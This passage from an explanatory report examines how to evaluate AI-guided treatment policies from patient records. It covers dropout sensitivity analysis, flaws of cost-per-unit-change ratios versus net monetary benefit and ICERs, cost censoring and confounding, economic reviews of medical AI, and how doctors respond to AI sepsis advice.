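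The 24-hour score was also the only clinical measurement in the recorded state that could change between the two treatment decisions, so the policy had no new clinical information at discharge for most patients.

### When patients disappear

Missing data affect a comparison most when one group has more of them than the other. Suppose an AI-guided clinic treats 100 patients for depression at $300 each. Sixty improve by an average of 6 points, and the other 40 drop out before their final score. A second clinic provides usual care, also at $300 each. Ninety of its 100 patients improve by an average of 4 points, and 10 drop out. The table divides the average cost by the average improvement.

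| Assumption about patients who vanished | AI-guided clinic | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $50 | $75 |
| They did not change | $83 | $83 |
| They fell by 2 points | $107 | $88 |

Among patients who stayed, the AI costs a third less per point. If the missing patients didn't change, both clinics average 3.6 points and the advantage disappears. If they got worse, usual care wins. (In practice, patients who leave early usually cost less, and cost records have gaps of their own.)

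Recorded information can narrow the range. Suppose the AI-guided clinic began with 50 mild and 50 severe patients. The 45 mild patients who stayed improved by an average of 7 points, and the 15 severe patients who stayed improved by an average of 3. Censoring weights count each remaining mild patient as 50/45 = 1.11 patients and each remaining severe patient as 50/15 = 3.33. The average improvement falls from 6 points to 5, and the cost per point rises from $50 to $60. Replacing each missing result with the average for that patient's severity group gives the same answer. Both methods assume that the severe patients who left did as well as the severe patients who stayed.

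Since nobody can check that assumption from the records, analysts can vary the unseen outcomes and find where the conclusion changes. If the missing patients changed by an average of x points at the AI-guided clinic and y points under usual care, the overall averages are

AI: 3.6 + 0.4x
Usual care: 3.6 + 0.1y

The AI is ahead whenever the average improvement among its missing patients (x) is greater than a quarter of the average improvement among usual care's missing patients (y). If usual care's missing patients improved by 4 points, like those who stayed, the AI's would need to have improved by more than 1. Clinicians can judge whether that is plausible, perhaps by tracing a few of the missing patients. Without that judgement, we can conclude very little from the records. If each missing patient could have improved or worsened by up to 20 points, the AI's average improvement could be anywhere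 from −4.4 to 11.6, and usual care's from 1.6 to 5.6.

For repeated decisions, analysts can add the same shift to every filled-in reward, rerun the evaluation for both policies, and find how large the shift must be to erase one policy's lead over the other. Small errors add up across steps. If 40% of rewards are missing at each of ten steps, overstating each filled-in reward by half a point raises a policy's value by 2 points.

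The shift may also need to differ between policies, because a policy can affect which patients have missing outcomes. In the depression study, the AI stopped treatment early for most simulated patients, while the always-treat rule treated everyone until the eighth session. If a real clinic collected scores only at sessions, almost all the missing eighth-week outcomes would be for patients under the AI policy.

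## What does a cost-per-outcome ratio measure?

The costs per point for the two clinics above are average cost divided by average improvement. Bennett and Hauser's cost per unit change (CPUC) starts from each patient's own ratio. This can change which policy looks cheapest. Neither ratio measures how much more improvement a payer would get by spending a little more.

### The formula and its special rule

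If a patient's treatment costs C, her score changes by Δ points and each session costs c, Bennett and Hauser define her CPUC as

CPUC = C / Δ, if Δ is at least 1
CPUC = C + (1 − Δ) × c, if Δ is less than 1

Four sessions at $250 each cost $1,000. A patient who gains 10 points has a CPUC of $100, and one who gains a single point has a CPUC of $1,000. The CPUC is $1,250 for a patient who doesn't change and $2,500 for one who gets worse by 5 points.

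Anyone who averages patients' ratios needs some rule of this kind. Plain division would give $10,000 for a gain of 0.1 points and no ratio for a patient who didn't change. It would give −$200 for the patient who got worse by 5 points, which looks cheaper than any improvement.

But the rule also puts a price on harm by counting each lost point as much as one extra session, and that price has no clinical basis. If a clinic replaced $250 individual sessions with $50 group sessions, the penalty for each lost point would drop from $250 to $50, although the harm would be the same. The cut-off at one point is arbitrary too. If the clinic relabelled the 40-point scale to run from 0 to 100, a fall of 2 points would become a fall of 5, and the penalty would double from three sessions to six.

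The effect of a one-point difference on CPUC also depends heavily on how much the patient changed overall. For a patient who has had four sessions, improving by 2 points instead of 1 lowers CPUC by $500, even though that difference is well within the scale's measurement error. Improving by 10 points instead of 9 lowers it by $11, and getting worse by 4 points instead of 5 lowers it by $250.

### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

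Suppose two patients cost $300 each, and one improves by 10 points and the other by 1. Their ratios are $30 and $300 per point, which average $165. Dividing the total cost of $600 by the total improvement of 11 points gives about $55 per point. Averaging the ratios gives a much higher figure because the patient who barely improved has such a high ratio.

Under another policy, two similar patients also cost $300 each and both improve by 4 points, so both methods give $75 per point. By the average of ratios, the second policy costs less than half as much per point as the first, but it produces 8 points for the same $600 instead of 11. A clinic might still prefer the second policy because it helps both patients, but that is a judgement about fairness and should be made openly.

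*Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) considers results that vary because the model is uncertain. It concludes that dividing averages follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas averaging ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. Andrews, in *Economic evaluation under ambiguity and structural uncertainties*, likewise warns against relying on a weighted average of ratios from different models. The two-patient example shows that the same problem arises when results vary between patients.

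The AI in the 2013 study minimises the expected value of the ratio, which is the first method. The published results don't fit the second method, which divides average cost by average improvement. If they had been calculated that way, a single session price should reproduce them all, but the implied price ranges from about $258 for the MDP to $347 for one version of Max Improve.

Dividing averages, with the session price left as c, gives 0.74c per point for the MDP and 1.69c for always treating. This makes the MDP's cost per point 57% lower than that of always treating, instead of 62% lower, so the main comparison barely changes. The comparison between settings of the AI changes much more. The CPUC of the $224 setting is 18% higher than that of the $189 setting, but the $224 setting uses only 2% more sessions per point.

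### Average and incremental ratios

Both methods count all the change since a patient's first session, including any that would have happened without treatment. Suppose untreated patients improve by 3 points on average, and a clinic can offer a short or a long course of therapy:

| Course | Cost | Improvement | Cost per point of change | Cost per point due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $600 | 5 points | $120 | $300 |
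| Long | $1,000 | 7 points | $143 | $250 |

The short course looks cheaper per point of change, but the long course is cheaper per point that treatment actually produced. Both columns contain average ratios, which compare each option with a fixed baseline. An incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) compares the options with each other:

ICER = (cost of A − cost of B) / (effect of A − effect of B)

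The long course costs $400 more and adds 2 points, so its ICER is $200 per point. Subtracting the 3 points of natural improvement doesn't change this figure, because they occur under both options.

*Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* (Graves, McKinnon and colleagues, 2005) gives an extreme example from 1975 of how far the two kinds of ratio can differ. For testing the same stool sample up to six times for signs of bowel cancer, the average cost was $2,451 per case found, but the sixth test cost $47 million for each additional case.

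An average ratio can also make a poor option look acceptable. Graves and colleagues re-analysed an Australian study that had used average ratios to recommend several kinds of bowel cancer screening. One was a colonoscopy every ten years, at about A$44,000 per year of life gained, below the study's limit of about A$65,000. But under the same assumptions, a barium enema (an X-ray examination) every five years cost A$17 million less than the colonoscopy and gained 53 more years of life. The barium enema therefore dominates the colonoscopy, meaning that it costs less and achieves more, and no payer who cares only about cost and health should choose a dominated option.

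A mixture of two options can also beat a third. This is called extended dominance. In the depression simulation, stopping after three sessions costs 3c per patient and produces 2.56 points. If the clinic instead gave 73% of patients the $189 version of the AI policy and the rest no treatment, it would spend the same amount and average 4.08 points, assuming, as the simulation does, that untreated patients stay the same. Graves and colleagues point out that splitting patients this way raises questions about fair access, so extended dominance is a weaker reason to reject an option.

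### How the lowest ratio can favour too little treatment

Another session lowers a patient's average cost per point only if the points it adds are cheaper than the ones she has already gained. The better treatment has worked so far, the harder that is. The table shows how much a patient would need to gain from a fourth $250 session for CPUC to favour it, if the gain were certain:

| Change after three sessions | CPUC if treatment stops | Gain needed from a fourth session |
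|---|---|---|
| −5 points | $2,250 | 1.0 point |
| No change | $1,000 | 1.0 point |
| +1 point | $750 | 0.3 points |
| +5 points | $150 | 1.7 points |
| +10 points | $75 | 3.3 points |

There is no obvious clinical reason for this pattern. A patient who has improved by 10 points must expect ten times as much improvement from the next session as one who has improved by 1 point, and a patient who has got worse must expect three times as much. In the earlier planning example, the fourth session that the AI skipped would have cost an average of $167 per extra point, so a payer willing to spend $200 per point would have wanted the patient to continue.

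Net monetary benefit puts the payer's valuation into the calculation. If λ is the most a payer will spend on one unit of health effect, the net monetary benefit of one option over another is

NMB = λ × (difference in effect) − (difference in cost)

A positive result favours the first option. To compare several options, analysts can calculate λ × effect − cost for each and choose the one with the highest result. If λ is $200 per point, a fourth session costing $250 is worth its cost if it adds at least 1.25 points, whatever happened in the first three.

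Bennett and Hauser dealt with the problem differently, by adding an outcome weight. The AI then minimises

CPUC + weight × (share of the largest possible improvement not yet achieved)

With a weight of 0, it minimises CPUC alone. They describe this as treating outcomes and costs as equally important, which is true only in percentage terms. A 10% larger improvement makes up for a 10% higher cost, but that doesn't mean the extra improvement is worth exactly what it costs.

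The table compares three weights with always treating. The last column is for a payer who values a point at 2c, twice the price of a session.

| Policy | CPUC | Average sessions | Average improvement | Cost per extra point, compared with the row above | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | $189.93 | 4.11 | 5.59 | – | 7.07c |
| Weight 3 | $223.74 | 4.68 | 6.24 | 0.88c | 7.80c |
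| Weight 10 | $249.03 | 4.92 | 6.35 | 2.2c | 7.78c |
| Always treat | $497.00 | 8.00 | 4.73 | dominated | 1.46c |

Weight 0 has the best CPUC. But moving from weight 0 to weight 3 adds 0.65 points for 0.57 extra sessions, or about 0.88c per extra point, which is worthwhile for a payer who values a point at 2c. Moving from weight 3 to weight 10 adds only 0.11 points for 0.24 extra sessions, or about 2.2c per extra point, which is slightly more than this payer would spend. Weight 3 therefore has the highest net benefit of the three settings.

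The margin over weight 10 is tiny, and in Bennett and Hauser's full results a weight of 5 does slightly better still, at 7.88c. Chance could easily explain these differences. With 500 simulated patients, the standard error of the average improvement is about 0.3 points, worth 0.6c to this payer. Even the gain of 0.65 points between weights 0 and 3 has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.5 if the two runs used independent patients. The example shows that the two criteria can disagree, but it doesn't establish which weight a clinic should use.

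Bennett and Hauser define the best policy as the one with the lowest CPUC, but they single out weight 3, which doesn't have the lowest CPUC, as apparently the best overall. That choice makes sense only if an extra point is worth at least 0.88c.

Always treating is still worse than all three AI settings. It uses more sessions and produces less improvement, so its net benefit is lower whatever a point is worth. The ratio overstates or understates the AI's lead, depending on the setting, but it correctly ranks the AI ahead of always treating.

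The dominance holds only within the simulation. If real patients got worse after stopping treatment and the $189 policy scored 1 point lower than always treating, the choice would depend on whether a payer would give up that point to save 3.89c per patient.

### Why negative ratios are ambiguous

Compared with always treating, the $189 AI policy costs 3.89c less and adds 0.86 points, so its ICER is −3.89c/0.86, or about −4.5c per point. The ICER of always treating compared with the AI policy is 3.89c/(−0.86), which is also about −4.5c per point, so the dominant and dominated policies have the same ICER.

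The size of a negative ratio is no more informative than its sign. Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse (2002), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, compare three treatments that save money and extend life:

| Treatment | Years of life gained | Cost saved | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| B | 2 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| C | 2 | $1,000 | −$500 |

B saves at least as much money and adds at least as many years as A or C, but its ICER falls between theirs. Ranking the treatments from lowest to highest ICER would put A first, and ranking them from highest to lowest would put C first.

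Positive ratios can mislead as well, because dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one. *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) describes one treatment that costs €200,000 more and adds 10 units of health, and another that costs €200,000 less and loses 10 units. Both have an ICER of €20,000 per unit. For a payer who values a unit at €30,000, the first has a net benefit of €100,000 and the second a net loss of €100,000. This matters for AI policies that reduce treatment, since they may well save money but worsen health.

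The problem is worse when the effect is uncertain. In a Canadian trial that Briggs and colleagues use as an example, implanted defibrillators cost C$49,115 more per patient than drug treatment and extended life by an average of 0.23 years, a ratio of about C$214,000 per year gained. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.12 to 0.57 years. As the gain shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises without limit, and once the gain becomes a loss, the ratio jumps to a large negative number. The confidence limits for the ratio were therefore C$86,800 and −C$408,000, which most readers would struggle to interpret. Net benefit doesn't jump in this way. If a year of life is valued at C$100,000, the defibrillator's net benefit is about −C$26,000, with an ordinary confidence interval around it. The AI's improvement over always treating is similarly uncertain, since its interval also includes zero.

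Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed measuring net benefit in units of health partly to avoid these difficulties with confidence intervals. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, goes further, arguing that health agencies don't need to report ICERs at all. Andrews makes the related point that decision-makers may make mistakes when they see an ICER instead of a net benefit and the size of the benefits and costs is unclear.

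### The case for simple ratios

Some health economists defend average ratios. Laska, Meisner and Siegel (1997), in *The usefulness of average cost-effectiveness ratios*, show that once analysts remove options ruled out by dominance or extended dominance, they can allocate money in order of increasing average ratio. In the depression study, analysts would start with weight 0 and move to a higher weight if the budget allowed, so the lowest ratio alone doesn't determine which weight to choose. Laska and colleagues also note that a treatment's average ratio doesn't depend on its competitors, whereas an ICER changes with the comparator.

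Simple ratios are also easy to read and calculate. A clinic manager can work out cost per point from bills and a four-question form. Net benefit requires a value for λ, which people may reasonably disagree about.

Payers who compare treatments for different diseases commonly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its health-related quality. The strongest practical argument for using another outcome is that the available data often don't allow QALYs to be calculated. Centerstone, for example, routinely collected Outcome Rating Scale scores instead. *Cost-effectiveness analysis for clinicians* notes that the choice of outcome depends on the available data, and that analysts can use a clinical measure such as HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar. Bennett and Hauser chose CPUC because it works with any outcome, including blood pressure and days in hospital.

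Ratios for different diseases can't be compared directly if they use different outcome measures. Nobody can say whether $189 per point on a depression scale is better value than $50 per unit of blood pressure. Even on one scale, a rise from 10 to 11 counts the same as a rise from 30 to 31, though patients may value them differently. There is also no agreed price for a point on the Outcome Rating Scale. For QALYs, NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, asks analysts to test results at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

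Researchers can help a payer choose a policy without knowing what a point of improvement is worth. If they report each policy's average cost and average improvement separately, anyone can calculate how much a point must be worth for the choice to change. For the choice between weights 0 and 3, that threshold is about 0.88 of a session per point. A clinic's managers, clinicians and patients can then discuss whether a point is worth that much to them.

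## How should costs and health gains from records be compared?

The threshold of 0.88 sessions per point includes only sessions as a cost and only the change in score as a benefit. A payer deciding whether to adopt an AI policy needs to consider other costs and benefits too. If the figures come from patient records, the cost estimates can be as biased as the outcome estimates.

### What to count

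An economic evaluation starts with a choice of perspective, meaning whose costs to count. A clinic pays for its therapists' time. An insurer pays the clinic's bills and also the hospital's if a patient relapses. A policy that ends therapy early could therefore save the clinic money but cost the insurer more if patients relapse. From society's perspective, patients' travel and lost working hours count too.

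The time horizon has to be long enough to include later effects. Analysts discount future costs and health gains, often by about 3% a year, so that $1,000 spent in 15 years counts as $642 today. Reinforcement learning usually discounts far more steeply, using factors that have no economic meaning. With the factor of 0.95 per four-hour block that Gottesman and colleagues used, a bill due in three days would count for only about 40% of its value.

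The health measure should cover harms as well as benefits, and the costs should include the licence, integration with the records system, staff time and monitoring that the AI requires. Suppose the AI costs a depression clinic $150,000 a year. In Bennett and Hauser's simulation, the $189 policy saves 3.89 sessions per patient compared with always treating, or about $970 if a session costs $250. The clinic would need about 154 patients a year to break even. With 500 patients, the AI would cost $300 per patient, almost a third of the saving.

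### Why bills are not costs

Suppose a hospital's list price for a scan is $1,000, an insurer has negotiated a price of $400, and each extra scan uses $150 of staff time and supplies. If an AI policy avoids one scan, the insurer saves $400, while the hospital saves $150 but loses $400 in income. If the insurer instead paid a fixed amount per patient, the hospital's income would not change and it would still save $150. Nobody saves the $1,000 list price, but it may be the only figure in the record. Markups also vary between services, so bills can make the cheaper of two treatments look more expensive.

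Incomplete follow-up can make average costs look too low. Suppose 100 patients need a year of care. Half cost $1,000 a month and half cost $3,000, so the true average is $24,000 per patient. If the hospital loses touch with a random half of each group after six months, the recorded costs average only $18,000.

Correcting this with a standard survival method, using dollars in place of time, gives an average of $28,000, which is too high. The method treats a patient lost after spending $6,000 as someone whose total is at least $6,000, and assumes that total would have been similar to those of patients whose recorded costs passed that amount. But all the patients lost at $6,000 were low-cost patients, while two-thirds of those who passed it were high-cost. Xu, Greene and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Approach for Optimizing the Cost-effective Individualized Treatment Rule*, call this induced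 informative censoring.

Their solution is to split the follow-up into intervals. In the example, the hospital has costs for all 100 patients in the first six months, and the average is $12,000. In the second six months it has costs for only 50, so each of them counts twice, and the average is again $12,000. Adding the two averages gives the correct total of $24,000 per patient. If patients with higher costs were more likely to leave, the weights would also have to depend on patients' characteristics, as with other kinds of dropout.

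Weighting alone becomes unreliable when many patients have incomplete follow-up. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, a learned rule chose the right treatment for 86% of patients when follow-up was complete, but for 56% when half the patients had incomplete follow-up. A doubly robust version stayed at 87%.

Patients who die stop incurring costs, so a policy that keeps more people alive may look expensive. Analysts need to measure cost and survival over the same period and report both.

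### Costs have confounders too

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who would cost more anyway. In the 200-patient hospital, suppose the drug adds $1,000 to the cost of every patient who takes it:

| Patients | Average cost with the drug | Average cost without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | $3,000 (20 patients) | $2,000 (80 patients) |
| Severe | $10,000 (80 patients) | $9,000 (20 patients) |
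| All | $8,600 | $3,400 |

The overall averages suggest that the drug adds $5,200, more than five times the true amount. The weights that corrected the recovery rate, 5 for treated mild patients and 1.25 for treated severe ones, also correct the cost:

Cost of treating everyone = (20 × 5 × $3,000 + 80 × 1.25 × $10,000) / 200 = $6,500

Usual care costs an average of $6,000 per patient, and treating everyone costs $6,500. Treating everyone raises recovery from 64% to 70%, so the extra $500 per patient works out to about $8,300 per extra recovery. An analyst who combined the weighted recovery rate with the unweighted cost of $8,600 would get about $43,000 per extra recovery. The cost and recovery estimates should come from the same patients and use the same weights.

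A few very expensive patients can make the cost estimate unstable, especially if they also have large weights. One treated mild patient with a $500,000 hospital stay would add about $12,500 to the estimated average cost, more than doubling it. Leaving the patient out would make the estimate steadier but ignore a real expense.

### Using net benefit as the reward

Analysts can also combine cost and health before the evaluation. Each patient's reward is then λ × health effect − cost, where λ is what the payer will spend per unit of health. If a recovery is worth $20,000, treating everyone is worth 0.70 × $20,000 − $6,500 = $7,500 per patient. Usual care is worth $6,800, so the policy's net benefit is $700 per patient.

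With repeated decisions, net benefit has the advantage of adding up:

total net benefit = (λe₁ − c₁) + (λe₂ − c₂) + … + (λe_T − c_T)

Here e is the health gained and c is the cost incurred after each decision. Suppose one therapy session costs $300 and adds 1 point of health, and the next costs $300 and adds 5. If a point is worth $200, the sessions' net benefits are −$100 and $700, which add up to the patient's total net benefit of $600. The sessions' costs per point are $300 and $60. Neither the sum of these ratios ($360) nor their average ($180) equals the patient's actual cost per point, which is $100 because the two sessions cost $600 and add 6 points.

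Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can therefore use net benefit as the reward at every step. A ratio would have to be a single reward at the end, which would make the policy's value an average of patients' ratios, with all the problems of that measure.

Analysts can also run FQE twice, once for health and once for cost. With linear regressions that use the same predictors, this gives the same net benefit as a single run. Separate runs let readers see both estimates and apply their own value of λ.

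### How uncertain is the net benefit?

To measure uncertainty, analysts use a joint bootstrap, which keeps each patient's costs, outcomes and treatments together in every resample. Here are ten invented results for treating everyone in the 200-patient hospital, compared with usual care:

| Resample | Extra recoveries per 100 patients | Extra cost per patient | Value of a recovery needed to break even |
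|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $500 | $8,333 |
| 2 | 2 | $400 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 9 | $600 | $6,667 |
| 4 | −1 | $450 | never |
| 5 | 12 | $650 | $5,417 |
| 6 | 5 | $300 | $6,000 |
| 7 | 7 | $550 | $7,857 |
| 8 | 3 | $500 | $16,667 |
| 9 | 10 | $700 | $7,000 |
| 10 | 7 | $350 | $5,000 |

If a recovery is worth $6,500, the policy has a positive net benefit in three of the ten resamples. That rises to seven at $10,000 and nine at $25,000. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the share of resamples with a positive net benefit against λ, the value placed on a recovery. In practice, analysts use a thousand or more resamples.

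This curve starts at zero because the policy never saves money. It levels off at 90% because in one resample the policy reduces recoveries, and no value of λ can make up for that.

Resampling costs and outcomes separately would distort the curve because it would remove the correlation between them. In the table, larger gains tend to come with larger costs, so the two partly offset each other in the net benefit. At $10,000 per recovery, the standard deviation of the net benefit is $327, but it would be about $412 if the two columns were unrelated.

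The curve describes uncertainty about an average, so a share of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of patients benefit. *Net benefit separation and the determination curve* (2019) proposes a separate measure that compares the spread of individual patients' net benefits under each treatment. The curve also doesn't account for hidden confounding, which would bias every resample in the same way.

### Learning a policy under a budget

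Instead of evaluating a finished policy, researchers can include cost when they learn one. The 200-patient hospital has at least three options:

| Policy | Average cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | $6,000 | 64% |
| Treat severe patients only | $6,000 | 65% |
| Treat everyone | $6,500 | 70% |

With a budget of $6,000 per patient, the hospital should treat only severe patients, which produces one more recovery per 100 patients than usual care at no extra cost. Extending treatment to everyone costs $10,000 per additional recovery. For a payer who values a recovery at $9,000, treating everyone is better than usual care but worse than treating only severe patients. An evaluation that compared treating everyone only with usual care would miss the best option.

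Xu and colleagues use net benefit to learn such rules. They estimate how much treatment would change each patient's net benefit, label the patients for whom it would rise, and train many decision trees to predict the label. Mistakes count for more in training when the estimated change is larger.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to intensive blood-pressure treatment, using 10,000 patients simulated from participants in SPRINT, a large US trial. With a year of life valued at $50,000, the rule treated 69% of patients (95% interval 49% to 84%). Over 15 years, its net benefit was $954 per patient higher than that of treating everyone, equivalent to about a week of life. With a year of life valued at $100,000, the difference was $821. The interval for the rule's net benefit was then about $15,000 wide. The interval for the difference could be much narrower, but they don't report it. The software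 and staff time needed to apply the rule could also use up much of this small gain.

In *Identifying optimally cost-effective dynamic treatment regimes with a Q-learning approach*, Illenberger, Spieker and Mitra (2021) studied the records of 13,722 US Medicare patients who had surgery for endometrial cancer, a cancer of the womb. Every six months for two years, a policy chooses radiation, chemotherapy or monitoring alone. The researchers fitted one series of regressions for survival and another for cost, then searched for simple if-then rules that gave the longest survival within each limit they set on average cost. Individual patients' costs can exceed the limit.

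The table shows their five policies and recorded care. The last column converts their ratios from months to years.

| Policy | Average cost | Average survival within 24 months | Cost per extra year of life, compared with policy I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded care | $33,831 | 22.86 months | – |
| I | $34,013 | 22.837 months | – |
| II | $35,728 | 22.861 months | $858,000 |
| III | $37,195 | 22.944 months | $355,000 |
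| IV | $38,018 | 22.966 months | $372,000 |
| V | $39,960 | 22.972 months | $527,000 |

At a limit of $50,000 per year of life, policy I is the best policy the search found. But recorded care cost $182 less than policy I, and patients lived less than a day longer. That difference is too small to mean anything, particularly as Illenberger and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They describe the results as similar, so the search found no clear improvement on what doctors were already doing.

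The two-year horizon also favours cheap policies. Patients survived an average of 22.86 of the 24 months, so even a perfect treatment could add little more than a month. Radiation and chemotherapy aim to prevent recurrence, and some of their benefit may come after two years. The records also don't include recurrence, which is often the reason for starting treatment after a period of monitoring, so late treatment could look less effective than it is.

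If the cost model is inaccurate, a policy chosen to meet a budget limit may spend more or less than intended. In the researchers' simulations, linear regression overestimated costs, so with a limit of 28 units it produced policies that actually cost about 26. A more flexible method used the budget more fully but sometimes exceeded it slightly. For the cancer data, the researchers chose linear regression because the flexible method's results varied with its random starting point.

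### A lower risk score is not a saving

Researchers sometimes infer savings without measuring costs. In *Reinforcement learning evaluation of treatment policies for patients with hepatitis C virus*, Oselio, Singal and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of deciding which patients should get expensive antiviral drugs first. They applied weighted importance sampling to the records of 3,792 US veterans. The outcome was a risk score, the predicted chance of developing cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) within a year. They conclude that the policy based on this score can reduce both risk and healthcare costs.

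| Policy | Estimated risk score | Patients treated | Untreated time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps based on one blood-test index | 0.028 | 2,019 | 7,041 |
| Regression on the same index | 0.026 | 1,914 | 7,743 |
| Regression on all variables | 0.023 | 1,637 | 8,877 |
| Risk-based | 0.016 | 1,844 | 7,968 |

The risk-based policy has an advantage in this test because the model used to score the policies is also used to select that policy's patients. Oselio and colleagues set the policy's two parameters by searching for the lowest estimated risk. This estimate accounts for treatment and cure, so it falls when the model's high-risk patients receive the drugs, but nobody checked whether fewer of those patients developed cirrhosis.

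The evidence for savings is a count of untreated time points, meaning days with a measurement but no treatment. The risk-based policy has 225 more than the regression on the blood-test index, or about one for every 17 patients. Delaying treatment saves little if the patient eventually needs the same drugs. For example, at an invented price of $25,000 per course and a 3% annual discount rate, a year's delay saves about $730.

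The number of patients treated matters more. At the same price, drugs under the risk-based policy would cost $1.8 million less than under the regression on the blood-test index, but $5.2 million more than under the regression on all variables. The regression on all variables also has the most untreated time points, although Oselio and colleagues write that it has significantly fewer than the risk-based policy.

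The risk-based policy could still be the best value if it prevents enough cirrhosis. To find out, researchers would need the costs of drugs, tests and liver disease over many years, and the same figures for usual care, which the results omit. They would also need to include treatment failures, because those patients incur drug costs with less benefit or none. Oselio and colleagues excluded 397 patients whom the drugs didn't cure and 138 who needed more than one course.

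### What do economic reviews of medical AI show?

Most published economic evaluations favour AI. In *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review presented in May 2026, Teali, Kolasa and colleagues found 34 studies, 27 based on models and seven on trials. Of the 30 that reported an ICER, 27 found AI cost-effective from at least one perspective or in at least one scenario. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (2025) covers 48 evaluations. AI was cost-saving or cost-effective in 89% of main analyses, but the review also found signs of systematic optimism.

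*A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) found that 36% of 98 evaluations clearly favoured AI. The share was 44% among the 51 high-quality studies, so weak methods alone don't explain the favourable results.

*Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 117 studies by Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, found that only 28% included the cost of implementing the AI and 57% the cost of running it. The reviewers also rated each system's readiness for clinical use on a scale from 1 to 9, and 63% of the studies evaluated systems at level 4 or 5. Much of the economic case for these systems rests on predictions of how they would perform in practice. Reporting was generally poor, and many studies did too little to validate their models or examine uncertainty.

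Few of these evaluations concern treatment policies. In Teali and colleagues' review, 26 of the 34 studies were mainly about diagnosis or screening, and *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (2026) found the same emphasis. An AI that reads scans can be tested against a confirmed diagnosis, whereas the effect of a treatment policy depends on outcomes nobody observed. Favourable results for diagnostic AI are therefore weak evidence that an AI treatment policy would be good value.

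### Reporting standards and payers' thresholds

*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) presents CHEERS-AI, a checklist for reporting economic evaluations of medical AI. It adds ten new items to an existing 28-item checklist and AI-specific detail to eight of the original items. Researchers should state which version of the AI they evaluated, whether it is locked or keeps learning, and what else a hospital needs to use it.

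Evaluations should also say whether clinicians can overrule the AI. Suppose the AI advises treating everyone in the 200-patient hospital, but doctors follow that advice for only a random half of the patients they would otherwise leave untreated. The gain would then be 3 points instead of 6. The extra drug costs would also halve, but the licence fee probably wouldn't.

When Elvidge and colleagues tried the checklist on nine published evaluations, they found five items that none of the evaluations reported adequately. Teali and colleagues found that none of their 34 studies modelled how the AI might learn over time or reported differences between the patients it was trained on and those it would serve. Completing the checklist exposes such gaps but doesn't remove confounding from the underlying estimates.

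Payers still need a value for λ. NICE uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, but only in its technology appraisals, which mostly assess medicines. The previous range was £20,000 to £30,000, and the April 2026 increase was the first in 20 years, according to the Office of Health Economics commentary *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE has proposed using the new range in all its guidance, but it is waiting for the government to decide whether to extend the range to digital products. The threshold for an AI treatment policy could therefore depend on which NICE programme assesses it.

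At these thresholds, even a small omitted cost can outweigh the health gain. In the precision-medicine review, the middle half of estimated health gains ran from 0.001 to 0.019 QALYs per patient. At £25,000 per QALY, those gains are worth £25 to £475. At the lower end, a licence fee of £30 per patient would exceed the value of the health gain.

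## What happened when learned policies were tested on patients?

The most direct check on a retrospective estimate is to use the policy in a hospital and compare patients' outcomes with those under usual care. Few learned policies have been tested this way. A bedside test also measures how doctors respond to the AI's advice, which old records can't show.

### The policy under test includes the doctor

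Doctors who see a recommendation may accept it, change it, delay it or ignore it. Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy. If m is the AI's recommendation for a patient in state s, and h(a | s, m) is the probability that a doctor who sees m gives treatment a, then the joint policy is

π_joint(a | s) = sum over all recommendations m of π(m | s) × h(a | s, m)

Off-policy evaluation usually estimates the value of π, the AI's own policy. That equals the value of the joint policy only if doctors always follow the AI's recommendations. Records from before the AI was in use contain no information about h, how doctors respond to recommendations, because none of the doctors had seen one.

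In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied both an AI's treatment policy and doctors' responses to it. For each sepsis patient, the AI finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and groups them by which of 12 treatments doctors gave. It then recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest hospital mortality. This method is open to confounding by indication. It also leaves an average of about eight past cases per treatment, so a rarely used treatment could have the lowest mortality by chance.

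Weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients estimated the AI's value at 2.97 points above the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale that combines survival with changes in organ failure. But the AI scored 1.43 points below the clinicians (−4.21 to 1.83) in cases where very different treatments seemed viable, and 2.98 points below (−6.24 to 1.38) in patients with many kinds of abnormal results. Both of these intervals include zero, so the AI may not be worse than clinicians in either group, but it did significantly worse in both groups than in other patients.

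The AI's overall lead is also doubtful. The AI agreed with doctors on fluids and diuretics 67.6% of the time, and the training records averaged 30 decisions per patient. If agreement were independent from one decision to the next, fewer than one patient in 100,000 would have received the treatment the AI recommended at every decision.

The researchers then gave each of 228 US critical-care doctors four to six written cases adapted from the records of complex patients. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each doctor handled one case without the AI and the others with one of three kinds of advice.

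| What doctors saw | Chose a treatment with the top rating | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

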